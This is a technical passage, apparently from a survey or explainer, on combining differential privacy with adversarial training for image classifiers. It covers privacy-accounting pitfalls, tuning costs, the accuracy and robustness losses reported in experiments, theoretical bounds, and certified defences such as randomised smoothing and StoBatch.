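Batch normalisation lets one training image affect the adversarial examples made from others. During training, it rescales each image's features using the average and spread of the features across the batch. Adding an image to the batch therefore changes how the network processes the other images, and so how PGD alters them. Switching the layer to its stored averages during the attack isn't enough if those averages were computed from the private images without noise. Group normalisation avoids the problem.

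A universal perturbation is a single alteration that fools the network on many images. If the program computes one from the whole batch and adds it to every image, one extra X-ray can change the perturbation added to all the others. In the worst case, each of 100 other clipped gradients keeps length C but reverses direction, a change of 2C. Including the extra X-ray's own gradient, the sum can change by 201C, while the privacy accounting is based on a maximum change of C. The hospital could avoid this by computing the perturbation from public X-rays.

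**Carrying perturbations over between batches** speeds up adversarial training by using the perturbations from one batch as starting points for the next, so each attack needs fewer steps. But a perturbation depends on the image it was made for, so information about one patient passes into another patient's gradient without any noise. Starting from the same patient's previous perturbation avoids this problem, because each patient's starting point then depends only on her own X-ray, the earlier weights and chance.

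Small programming choices can introduce the same flaw. For example, an attack might keep running until it has fooled the network on every image in the batch. One X-ray that is hard to attack would then give PGD more steps on all the others. A fixed number of steps, or a separate stopping rule for each image, avoids this.

### Adversarial examples from another model

A hospital might make its adversarial examples with a separate, more accurate network. If it trained that network on the same X-rays without privacy protection, the guarantee fails even if the program attacks each image separately. The applicant's X-ray influenced that network's weights, which affect everyone's adversarial examples, and no noise was added to mask its influence. In ordinary DP-Adv, the applicant's X-ray also affects the attack through the weights, but those weights come from noisy steps whose privacy loss the accountant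 has counted.

Hu and colleagues list pre-training as one of the steps that can undermine a guarantee in this way. Their method requires a limit on how much one record can change the pre-processing, and no useful limit is known for an ordinary neural network. The hospital can instead train the other network only on public data, which adds no privacy loss, or train it with DP-SGD and count the privacy loss from both runs. If each run has ε = 3, simple composition gives a total of 6. The same applies to a network that only supplies the initial weights.

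### The privacy cost of tuning

The privacy accounting for DP-Adv covers one training run, but a hospital would normally try several values of the clipping norm, the learning rate and the share of adversarial loss, and keep the best model. Xiang, Wang and colleagues complain in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) that researchers often tune a private algorithm exhaustively but count the privacy loss of only a single run.

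Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show how a setting can leak information even if nobody publishes the tuning runs. They trained a simple classifier without privacy on 40 synthetic points, with one setting that controlled how heavily training penalised errors. After they added eight outliers to one class, a value of about 8 worked best. Without the outliers, raising the setting reduced accuracy. Someone who learned only the chosen value could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data. They constructed the example to make this point, and a single X-ray would rarely have so much effect. But the example shows that tuning without privacy and then doing one private run at the chosen setting doesn't give the full guarantee.

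The simplest safe method is to make every tuning run private and add up the ε values. If the hospital tries 20 settings with ε = 3 each, the total is 60. When δ is above zero, a more careful composition analysis gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. Releasing only the best model doesn't necessarily reduce the total. Papernot and Steinke describe an algorithm with δ = 0 for which releasing the best of m runs has a privacy loss of mε.

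A small change to the procedure makes tuning much cheaper:

1. Draw the number of runs K at random from a suitable distribution, and keep it secret.
2. For each run, pick a setting at random from a list fixed in advance, and train privately.
3. Release only the best model and its setting.

An attacker who sees a good model can't tell whether it came from a few runs or many, and this uncertainty protects the data. Liu and Talwar showed in 2019 that if each run is ε-differentially private (with δ = 0) and the number of runs, K, follows a geometric distribution, then the whole search is 3ε-differentially private. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution.

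DP-SGD has a δ above zero, so Papernot and Steinke also give a result in terms of Rényi differential privacy, a related definition that measures the privacy loss at different orders a > 1. Let R(a) be the loss of one run at order a. If K follows the logarithmic distribution with parameter p, the loss of the whole search is at most

$$R'(a) = R(a) + \left(1-\frac1b\right)R(b) + \frac{\ln(1/p)}{b} + \frac{\ln \mathbb{E}[K]}{a-1}$$

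for any order b > 1. Adding ln(1/δ)/(a − 1) converts the result to an ordinary ε, and the analyst picks the values of a and b that make ε smallest. The table applies this to a training run with R(a) = 0.1a and δ = 10⁻⁶, a case that Papernot and Steinke also plot.

| Number of runs | ε, random number with this average | ε, fixed number with costs added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tuning) | – | 2.45 |
| 10 | 3.74 | 8.43 |
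| 100 | 4.32 | 33.5 |

An average of ten runs therefore raises ε by about half, and increasing the average to 100 adds little more. But the hospital can't use early results to choose later settings, as popular Bayesian tuning methods do. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues still described private tuning as "in its infancy".

The actual privacy loss from tuning may be lower than these bounds. Xiang and colleagues confirmed that the general bound can't be improved for every algorithm, but they proved a better one for DP-SGD. In their tests with the most realistic attacker, tuning added hardly any measurable leakage, though a hospital that wants to state a guarantee still has to use a proven bound.

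According to Papernot and Steinke, comparing models by their accuracy on the training set uses up more of the privacy budget, unlike comparing them on held-out records. But if the hospital's held-out X-rays also come from patients, the choice of model can reveal something about those patients, who need protection too. The hospital can avoid both problems by comparing the models on public images.

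Choosing a checkpoint, meaning the weights from one point during training, adds less privacy loss than choosing between runs. It is useful in adversarial training because early stopping reduces robust overfitting. The standard accounting already covers an attacker who sees the weights after every step, so the hospital can compare all the checkpoints on public images without increasing ε. If it compares them on the training X-rays, it has to account for that use of the data. It also can't choose among checkpoints without further accounting and still claim a smaller ε that holds only if the attacker never sees the earlier weights. *The Last Iterate Advantage* investigates guarantees that assume the earlier weights stay hidden.

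### When the accounting describes a different algorithm

The remaining failures come from mismatches between the program and the formula for ε. They affect DP-SGD and DP-Adv equally.

At each step, the usual accounting treats the noisy sum of the clipped gradients as the output. The program then divides this sum to get an average. Dividing by a constant such as 100 is post-processing and adds no leakage. But *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* shows that the usual accounting can understate the leakage if the divisor depends on the data. The actual number of images in the batch, which the printed DP-Adv algorithm divides by, depends on the data. So does the expected number N·q, which the original DP-SGD uses, because N is one larger when the applicant's X-ray is in the dataset.

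The second problem is that the noise level could reveal whether an X-ray was added. For a hospital with 10,000 X-rays, adding one more makes the averaged noise only 0.01% smaller. A network with a million weights gives the attacker a million samples of the noise at each step. By a rough calculation, over 10,000 steps she could estimate the noise level to within about 0.0007%, which is easily precise enough to detect the difference. She would need to see every noisy gradient and know the other X-rays well enough to separate the noise from the rest of the gradient. Few real attackers could do this, but the differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold against one who can.

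Rounding can make the difference much larger. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* reports that recent versions of Opacus round N·q down to a whole number. With q = 0.01, a dataset of 10,000 X-rays gives a divisor of 100, and a dataset of 9,999 gives 99. The noise level then differs by 1%, which the same attacker could detect from a single step. Removing one image doesn't change the rounded number at most dataset sizes, but differential privacy has to hold at every size.

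Dividing by the actual batch size may leak less in the hospital's case. The attacker could work out how many images were in each batch, but that number varies by about 10 from batch to batch, and adding the applicant to the dataset raises its average by only 0.01. The usual proof still doesn't cover this leak.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* also tested four published training methods that divide by one of these two numbers. In a single training step, all four leaked more than the usual accounting allows. The tests used datasets of four and five records, because larger ones would have taken too much computation, and a noise multiplier of 10, which makes the discrepancy easier to see. The tests confirm that this accounting is wrong for these methods, but they don't measure how much a model trained on 10,000 X-rays would leak.

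Another common mismatch is to shuffle the data but report the ε for random sampling. With random sampling, the applicant's X-ray may appear in several batches during a pass through the data, or in none. With shuffling it appears exactly once, so evidence that it was missing from most of the batches makes it more likely to be in the others. The steps are no longer independent, so the formula for random sampling doesn't apply. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* notes that Chua and colleagues have analysed the privacy of shuffled training separately. A hospital that shuffles its X-rays needs to use an analysis of that kind.

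## How much accuracy and robustness does the combination cost, and why?

In published experiments, adding differential privacy to adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 23 percentage points and robust accuracy by up to 30 points. The losses were smallest for a model that had already learned good features from public images, and largest for small networks trained from scratch. Part of the loss comes from a conflict that is fairly well understood in theory. Robust classification tolerates less error in the weights, and private training adds random error to them.

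### The joint experiments

Thakkar and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network from scratch with DP-Adv on three datasets. Bu and Zhang combined adversarial training with DP-SGD on the last layer of their pre-trained network. The third set of figures comes from *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022), which reports clean accuracy on MNIST in numbers but robust accuracy only in plots. The table gives clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it, in per cent. Perturbation budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm unless the table says otherwise.

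| Experiment | ε | γ | Attack | Adversarial training alone | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues, MNIST | 1 | 0.25 | PGD | 99.11 / 94.59 | 94.70 / 73.15 |
| Thakkar and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.15 | PGD | 85.72 / 76.71 | 72.50 / 46.99 |
| Thakkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8/255 | PGD | 65.97 / 33.69 | 43.08 / 24.37 |
| Hayes, Balle and Kumar, MNIST | 3.8 | – | – | 99.20 / – | 94.43 / – |
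| Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 2 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 93.42 / 66.99 | 90.46 / 53.61 |
| Same, weaker privacy | 8 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 93.42 / 66.99 | 91.70 / 57.84 |
| Same, ℓ2 attack | 2 | 0.5 (ℓ2) | PGD, 20 steps | 93.88 / 71.22 | 91.07 / 70.54 |

The newest of these experiments is from 2024. Thakkar and colleagues write that Bu, Li and Zhao had earlier reported that DP-Adv was more accurate and more robust than StoBatch.

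Comparisons are mostly meaningful only within a row. The two CIFAR-10 models with 24% and 54% robust accuracy differ in ε, architecture and training budget, and only one of them used ImageNet. Bu and Zhang also trained their ℓ∞ models against a perturbation budget of only 2/255 but tested them at 8/255, while Thakkar and colleagues trained at 8/255. On MNIST, the network with ε = 1 has slightly higher clean accuracy than the one with ε = 3.8, although its privacy guarantee is much stronger. Differences in network, budget or tuning evidently mattered more in that comparison than the nearly fourfold difference in ε.

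A bigger worry is that every robust accuracy in the table was measured with PGD. If private training masked the gradients here, as it did in some of Boenisch and colleagues' networks, the true loss of robustness is larger than the table shows. Bu and Zhang tried other attacks only on models without adversarial training, so those results don't settle the question.

### Compared with the best non-private models

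RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The averages across all 98 are 87.49% and 53.44%, respectively.

The combined model of Thakkar and colleagues has about a third of the leader's robust accuracy, but most of that gap has nothing to do with privacy. Their adversarially trained network scored only 33.69% even without privacy, because four layers are too few for this task. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a medium-sized network, PreActResNet-18, reaches 46.95% under AutoAttack with ordinary PGD training.

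Bu and Zhang's private model at ε = 2 looks much better. Its robust accuracy of 53.61% is almost exactly the RobustBench average, and its clean accuracy is three points above average. It also matches a non-private, adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Bu and Zhang include for comparison (87.03% clean and 53.49% robust). The comparison with RobustBench favors the private model, though, because RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a stronger attack than the PGD used on the private model. Even so, the private model's robust accuracy is at least 21 points below the RobustBench leader's.

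Adversarial training alone also reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points. For the 41 models where he could find a figure for exactly the same architecture, the loss was 7.9 points. A developer who goes from ordinary training to the combination takes this loss in addition to the loss from privacy. The table above leaves out the loss from adversarial training because both of its columns use it.

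### Lower accuracy or greater fragility?

A combined model can have low robust accuracy because it misclassifies many images even without an attack, or because attacks easily change its correct predictions. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly separates these two causes. The ratio is the share of correct predictions that survive the attack, as long as the attack doesn't correct any mistakes.

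On CIFAR-10, 51% of correct predictions survived attack in Thakkar and colleagues' non-private network, and 57% did in the private one. The private network had lower robust accuracy only because it classified fewer unperturbed images correctly. On the easier datasets, privacy made correct predictions much easier to overturn. The share that survived fell from 95% to 77% on MNIST and from 89% to 65% on Fashion-MNIST. With privacy at ε = 2, the share for Bu and Zhang's pre-trained model fell from 72% to 59%.

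The CIFAR-10 comparison may understate how much differentially private training lowers accuracy. Thakkar and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, and the non-private network's training accuracy kept rising while its test accuracy did not. With early stopping, the non-private network might have scored above 33.69%.

Thakkar and colleagues also trained networks with DP-SGD alone. Adding adversarial training to private training reduced clean accuracy from 54.62% to 43.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.85% to 72.50% on Fashion-MNIST. On both datasets, the combination was less accurate than either defence alone. On MNIST, accuracy barely changed (94.67% and 94.70%). Thakkar and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

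In Bu and Zhang's results, adversarial training improved robust accuracy much less with privacy than without it. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the gain was 29.5 points without privacy (from 53.56% to 83.07%) but only 6.7 points at ε = 2 (from 68.85% to 75.56%). At 8/255, the gains were 59 points without privacy and 14 points with it. The private model started higher because tuning had already made it fairly robust.

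The accuracy loss also grew with the perturbation budget. Compared with the non-private model, the private one lost 3 points on clean images, 5 at 2/255, 8 at 4/255 and 13 at 8/255. Weakening the privacy guarantee from ε = 2 to ε = 8 recovered only 4 of the 13 points, even though it requires much less noise. I suspect clipping causes part of the remaining loss, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of noise.

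Under the ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, private training lowered accuracy by less than one point at ε = 2, and at ε = 4 and ε = 8 the private models were slightly more robust than the non-private one. But adversarial training contributed nothing to the result at ε = 2, where a private model scored 71.99% without it and 70.54% with it.

One explanation for such losses, from *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), is that clipping and noise slow convergence, so training ends with a less smooth decision boundary. Training for longer is a poor remedy, because at a fixed ε, more steps require more noise in each step.

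### How noise and a smaller margin combine

Hayes, Balle and Kumar analyse this conflict for a linear classifier trained on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. They derive convergence bounds for ordinary training, robust training, private training, and training that is both robust and private. In their bounds, privacy adds a term proportional to the dimension times the noise variance, and robustness shrinks the margin, which is the distance between the data and the boundary.

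The version below is simpler than the one in Hayes, Balle and Kumar's paper. It has the same two ingredients but comes from the standard analysis of gradient descent. Suppose each record x is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, and some unit vector u separates the classes with margin κ, so that y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ κ for every record, where the label y is 1 or −1. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget γ smaller than κ, and training minimises the logistic loss. Hayes, Balle and Kumar instead write γ for the margin and c for the attacker's budget.

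1. The best attack on a linear classifier pushes the record straight towards the boundary. This lowers y⟨θ, x⟩ by γ‖θ‖, so the loss on the altered record is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\langle\theta,x\rangle + \gamma\|\theta\|})$.
2. Weights of length R in the direction u therefore have an adversarial loss of at most $e^{-R(\kappa-\gamma)}$. For this to be as small as 1/T, R has to be ln T/(κ − γ). A larger budget means that training has to travel further to reach good weights.
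3. Each of the T training steps uses all the records and moves the weights a little closer to this target, on average, as long as the loss is still high. The noise moves them in a random direction. If it has standard deviation s in each coordinate of the averaged gradient, it adds η²ds² to the expected squared distance from the target at every step.

Adding up the T steps, starting from zero weights, gives

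$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t)\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{T} + \frac{(\ln T)^2}{\eta\,T(\kappa-\gamma)^2} + \eta\,d\,s^2$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the average adversarial loss on the training set. The formula holds for learning rates η up to 1/(1 + γ)² and assumes a clipping norm large enough to leave every gradient as it is. Setting γ = 0 gives the bound without robustness, and setting s = 0 gives the bound without privacy.

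Robustness increases the second term. With a margin of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, the remaining margin is 0.05, and the term is four times as large as without the attacker. At a budget of 0.09, it is a hundred times as large. Without privacy, the hospital can compensate by training longer, since the term shrinks as T grows.

With privacy it can't, because of the third term. More steps don't reduce it. A smaller learning rate does, but that increases the second term. The best compromise makes the two equal, and together they come to

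$$\frac{2\,s\sqrt{d}\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}\,(\kappa-\gamma)}$$

The dimension and the lost margin now multiply each other. At a fixed ε, the noise s must grow in proportion to √T/(εN), where N is the number of records, so √T cancels and the bound is proportional to √d·ln T/(εN(κ − γ)). If the attacker's budget removes half the margin, the hospital needs twice as many patients, or twice the ε, to get the same bound. Hayes, Balle and Kumar similarly conclude that the dimension-dependent term from privacy "compounds the difficulties" of robust learning.

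The formula may also explain why Bu and Zhang's combination lost comparatively little accuracy and robustness. In a linear classifier, d is the number of inputs, but in a neural network it is the number of trainable weights. Training only the last layer greatly reduces d, and good pre-trained features can separate the classes with a larger margin than raw pixels do.

These are all upper bounds. Hayes, Balle and Kumar explicitly do not claim that theirs are tight, and the simplified version above isn't tight either. As with Xu and Chen's bound, actual training could do much better.

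### The curvature argument

Hayes, Balle and Kumar add a second explanation, based on the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. Where the curvature is high, a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. They argue that a larger perturbation budget increases the curvature, and they expect a model in a high-curvature region to generalise worse. Private training makes high curvature more harmful because it adds noise that repeatedly shifts the weights.

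For the linear classifier above, the effect is easy to calculate. Random noise raises the loss in proportion to the total curvature, which is the sum of the second derivatives over all d weights. For one record this sum is

$$p(1-p)\,\|x'\|_2^2 + \frac{(d-1)\,p\,\gamma}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

where x′ is the altered record and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label on it. The first term is there in ordinary training too, with x in place of x′. It comes from a single direction in the space of weights, the direction of the record itself. The second term exists only in adversarial training. It comes from the other d − 1 directions, because turning θ away from a good direction now matters whichever way it turns.

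For an MNIST-sized input with d = 784, a budget of 0.1, weights of length 10, a record of length 1 and p = 0.1, the first term is about 0.09 and the second about 0.78. The same noise therefore does nearly ten times as much damage as in ordinary training at the same p. This is because DP-SGD adds noise equally in every direction, including those where the adversarial loss has extra curvature.

The paper's abstract and main text contradict each other on whether raising the clipping norm C increases or decreases curvature, so it is hard to use the paper to choose C. Curvature also has no simple relationship to generalisation in deep networks, so the argument offers a plausible mechanism for a loss of accuracy or robustness but does not prove that the loss occurs.

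### Longer gradients

*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) examines how private adversarial training is without added noise. Training picks its batches at random, so each batch's gradient differs a bit from the gradient over the whole dataset, and the paper treats this variation as if it were privacy noise.

Their central quantity is the "robustified intensity". At step t it is

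$$I_t = \frac{\text{longest possible gradient in adversarial training}}{\text{longest possible gradient in ordinary training}}$$

and the value I for a whole run is the fourth root of the average of $I_t^4$. In practice they estimate it from the longest gradient in each batch. It is usually above 1. In their experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it rose with the perturbation budget, and models with a higher intensity had higher robust accuracy.

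They then assume that the batch gradients follow a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale b. Standard composition results give a guarantee of roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{2\,L\,I}{N\,b}\sqrt{2T\ln\frac{N}{\delta'}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\delta'}{N}$$

where L is the typical size of the longest gradient in ordinary training and δ′ is a number that the analyst chooses. The value of ε is I times what the same formula gives for ordinary training. He and colleagues conclude that more robustness means less privacy. They also found that membership inference attacks were more accurate against models with a higher intensity.

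The claim that adversarial training is differentially private without added noise shouldn't be taken literally. He and colleagues support the Laplace assumption with histograms that resemble a Laplace curve, but differential privacy has to hold for every possible outcome. An attacker who knew the weights before a step and had all the other records could list every gradient that a batch without the job applicant's X-ray could have produced. If the actual gradient isn't on the list, she knows that the X-ray was in the batch, and only added noise can rule this out.

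A smaller problem is that the comparison with ordinary training uses the same scale b for both, while the histograms suggest that b can differ. On CIFAR-100 after 80,000 steps, the fitted scale was 0.17 for ordinary training and 0.26 for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255. Since ε is proportional to I/b, an intensity I of up to about 1.5 would then leave the formula's ε no higher than for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 the scales were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.14).

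The formula gives only an upper bound on ε, so a higher value doesn't prove that a model leaks more. Hayes had found settings in which the robust model leaks less. The attack results of He and colleagues support their conclusion better than their theorem does.

The intensity $I_t$ still helps explain why the combination loses accuracy and robustness, because it measures the size of the clipping problem in DP-Adv. To leave every gradient intact, the hospital would need a clipping norm $I_t$ times as large as in DP-SGD, and would therefore have to add $I_t$ times as much noise.

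### Is the cost unavoidable?

The analyses up to this point concern particular training methods, and a cleverer method might avoid the cost. To rule that out, one needs a lower bound that applies to every method. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces*, prove such bounds for a simple problem. A halfspace is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. Its inputs again have length at most 1, and some halfspace separates the classes with an ℓ2 margin of κ. (Ghazi and colleagues also write γ for the margin.)

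The measure here is the number of records a learner needs to find a classifier with a small error rate. A robust learner has to find one whose error rate stays small when an attacker can move each input by 0.9κ. The requirement is not set at the full κ because a private learner that has to output a halfspace can't meet it with any finite number of records.

The table gives the number of records needed when ε is a fixed constant and d is at least 1/κ². It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

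| Requirement | No privacy | Private, δ = 0 | Private, δ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1/κ² | 1/κ² | 1/κ² |
| Accurate and robust | 1/κ² | d | √d/κ |

Neither robustness alone nor privacy alone requires extra records here. The number of records depends on the dimension d only when both are required. For the hospital's X-rays, d is 50,176. With a margin of 0.1, the entries come to 100 records for either requirement by itself, 50,176 for both with δ = 0, and about 2,240 for both with δ above zero. These figures are useless as forecasts because the constants are missing, but their ratios show how quickly the number of records needed can grow in high dimensions.

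The proof for δ = 0 is short enough to sketch:

1. In d dimensions there is room for a huge number K of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. K grows exponentially with d.
2. For each direction w, Ghazi and colleagues define a tiny learning problem with two possible records. The point 1.01κw has the label +1, and the point −1.01κw has the label −1.
3. Take the positive point of one problem and the negative point of another. They are less than 1.8κ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.9κ can move both to the same place. No classifier can give that place two labels, and so no classifier is robust for both problems.
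4. A learner therefore needs a different answer for each of the K problems. But if it is private, it can't react too strongly to its data. Exchanging all n records for those of another problem means n removals and n additions, and by group privacy this changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon n}$.
5. Suppose the learner succeeds at least half the time on every problem. When it receives data from the first problem, it must then give a correct answer for each of the others with a probability of at least $\tfrac12 e^{-2\varepsilon n}$. These answers exclude one another, so the K probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This requires n ≥ ln(K/2)/(2ε), which is proportional to d/ε.

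Step 3 fails without the attacker, because a halfspace then classifies both points of a problem correctly if its direction is less than 90 degrees from w, so a single halfspace solves about half of all the problems. To be robust, its direction has to be within about 27 degrees of w, and in high dimensions hardly any of the K directions are that close to a given one. The learner therefore has to locate w quite precisely, which is difficult because privacy restricts precise information about the data.

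This lower bound holds for any learner, including one whose classifier isn't a halfspace. Ghazi and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs about d/ε records, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

Their algorithm for δ > 0 resembles DP-Adv. At each step it takes a random batch and finds the records that the current halfspace does not classify correctly with a margin of 0.95κ, which are the records for which an attacker with that budget would succeed. It adds them to the weights, with a minus sign for the negative class, then adds Gaussian noise. It stops when a noisy count of such records is low enough. Earlier methods also needed only about √d/κ records, but their running time grew with the square of the number of records, while this one's is proportional to nd/κ. Ghazi and colleagues tested it on MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, and reported reasonable accuracy.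 Their private halfspaces also resisted adversarial noise better than neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

The number of records this algorithm needs agrees with the convergence bound above, in which N grows in proportion to √d/(ε(κ − γ)). For δ > 0, however, the lower bound of √d/κ applies only to learners that output a halfspace. For other learners, the best lower bound Ghazi and colleagues give is 1/κ², the same as for private learning without robustness. DP-SGD uses δ > 0 and a neural network is not a halfspace, so their theorems don't settle whether a private network needs more records to be robust.

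## Can one model carry proofs of both privacy and robustness?

Yes, one model can carry both proofs. The hospital can train its network with DP-SGD, which provides the privacy proof. It can then classify each incoming X-ray by the network's most common prediction across many noisy copies, which can prove that a small alteration won't change the result. Neither proof weakens the other. But the robustness proof covers only small alterations, and few predictions qualify for it unless the network has also trained on noisy images.

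### One inequality, two kinds of neighbour

The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD is an inequality about neighbouring training sets, which differ by one record. In 2019, Lecuyer and colleagues applied the same inequality to a single image. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* explains that their method, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. PixelDP adds random noise to the image or to a hidden layer of the network, which makes the class scores random too.

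Let $\mathbb{E}f_k(x)$ be the average score of class k, between 0 and 1. If the noise makes the scores private for every alteration α of size at most 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}f_k(x) \le e^{\varepsilon_r}\,\mathbb{E}f_k(x+\alpha) + \delta_r$$

The subscript r marks robustness parameters, which are unrelated to the ε and δ of the training run. An attacker can't push the winning class's average score below $e^{-\varepsilon_r}(\mathbb{E}f_k(x) - \delta_r)$, or raise another class's above $e^{\varepsilon_r}\mathbb{E}f_i(x) + \delta_r$. The prediction is safe if the first number is larger than the second for every other class:

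$$\mathbb{E}f_k(x) > e^{2\varepsilon_r}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb{E}f_i(x) + (1+e^{\varepsilon_r})\,\delta_r$$

With average scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\delta_r = 0$, this holds for any $\varepsilon_r$ below about 1.1.

PixelDP doesn't protect the privacy of the people in the training set. The job applicant's X-ray may have influenced the weights by any amount, and noise added at prediction time doesn't undo that. DP-SGD does protect their privacy, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because limiting one patient's influence on the weights doesn't limit how sharply the trained network's output changes as its input image changes.

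### Randomised smoothing

A later method uses the votes directly and usually gives a stronger guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents both methods and calls randomised smoothing one of the cleanest certified defences. To smooth a classifier, the hospital adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and takes the majority class.

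Let $p_A$ be the winning class's share of the votes and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no alteration with an ℓ2 length below

$$r = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the majority. *Augment then Smooth* relies on this result, in which $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula comes from a worst case:

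1. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes can change only so much.
2. The winning class loses most if its region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Its share then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/s)$.
3. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/s)$.
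4. The two shares meet at the radius in the formula.

Suppose s = 0.5 and the vote is 0.9 to 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With the classic privacy formula for Gaussian noise, PixelDP's condition gives a radius of only about 0.2 for the same noise and scores, because a single pair $(\varepsilon_r, \delta_r)$ coarsely describes how the two noise distributions overlap.

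With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.64 can change one pixel of the hospital's X-ray by 163 grey levels, or all 50,176 pixels by about 0.7 levels each. An attack that changes every pixel by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 7, far outside the 0.64 radius.

The true vote shares are unknown, so the hospital must estimate them. *Augment then Smooth* uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. If 9,000 copies vote for the winner, the cautious estimate of $p_A$ is about 0.89 and the radius shrinks to 0.61. Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.2 × s. More noise raises this limit, but it also hides the features that distinguish the classes, so the vote becomes less decisive.

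Smoothing does not change the ε of the training run, because the vote uses only the finished weights, the submitted image and fresh noise, which makes it post-processing. The radius formula works for any network, including one with noisy weights. The hospital can therefore prove the two properties separately.

### StoBatch

StoBatch, the method of Phan and colleagues, instead tries to obtain both proofs from the same noise. Training works roughly as follows:

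1. Add Laplace noise to the pixels of all training images and divide the images into fixed batches that don't overlap.
2. Pass them through an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input, with further noise on its hidden layer.
3. Make adversarial examples from the noisy images of a second batch, using several attacks and a random budget. The attacks aim away from the network's predicted label, because using the true label could reveal it.
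4. Update the weights on a weighted average of the loss on the noisy images and the loss on the adversarial examples. The true labels enter here, so StoBatch approximates the loss by a polynomial and adds noise to the terms that contain them.

The program draws its noise once and puts each image in only one batch, so according to the paper, the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of training steps. Fixed batches also let several machines work in parallel, each with one batch of noisy images and another for making adversarial examples. A run with 200 attack steps per example took about three days in parallel, compared with over 30 days when processing one batch at a time.

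At prediction time, StoBatch runs the network repeatedly with fresh noise and applies a test like PixelDP's. If the input noise alone certifies alterations up to size κ and the hidden-layer noise alone up to size φ, the combination certifies κφ/(κ + φ), which is half of either when the two are equal. The combined classifier partly offsets this reduction by multiplying the scores from the two layers, which widens the gap between classes.

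The experiments mainly compared StoBatch with SecureSGD, an earlier combination of DP-SGD and PixelDP. On MNIST with ε = 0.2, StoBatch was 82.7% accurate under attack and SecureSGD 41.6%. Both figures are averages over six ℓ∞ attack sizes and up to 2,000 attack steps.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, StoBatch | 45.3 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-10, SecureSGD | 29.1 | 19.6 |
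| Tiny ImageNet, StoBatch | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SecureSGD | 9.0 | 8.7 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions are certified against perturbations up to the stated size. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest attack of that size, unlike accuracy measured under a particular attack.

One of these results looks too good, and it is a warning sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by only 4.8% on average as the attack size rose tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. StoBatch's pixels run from −1 to 1, so 0.5 is a quarter of the range, about eight times the usual attack size of 8/255.

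The privacy claim has a more serious problem, at least as printed. For pixel noise of scale b, the paper takes the privacy loss from the noisy images to be ε = 1/b. But exchanging one image for another can change each of its d pixels by up to 2, so the usual calculation for Laplace noise gives ε = 2d/b, which is 1,568 times as large for MNIST's 784 pixels. The printed algorithm also adds the same noise vector to every image, so anyone who knew one original and saw the noisy batch could work out the noise and subtract it from the other images. The trained weights may leak less, but the proof depends on the noisy images being private.

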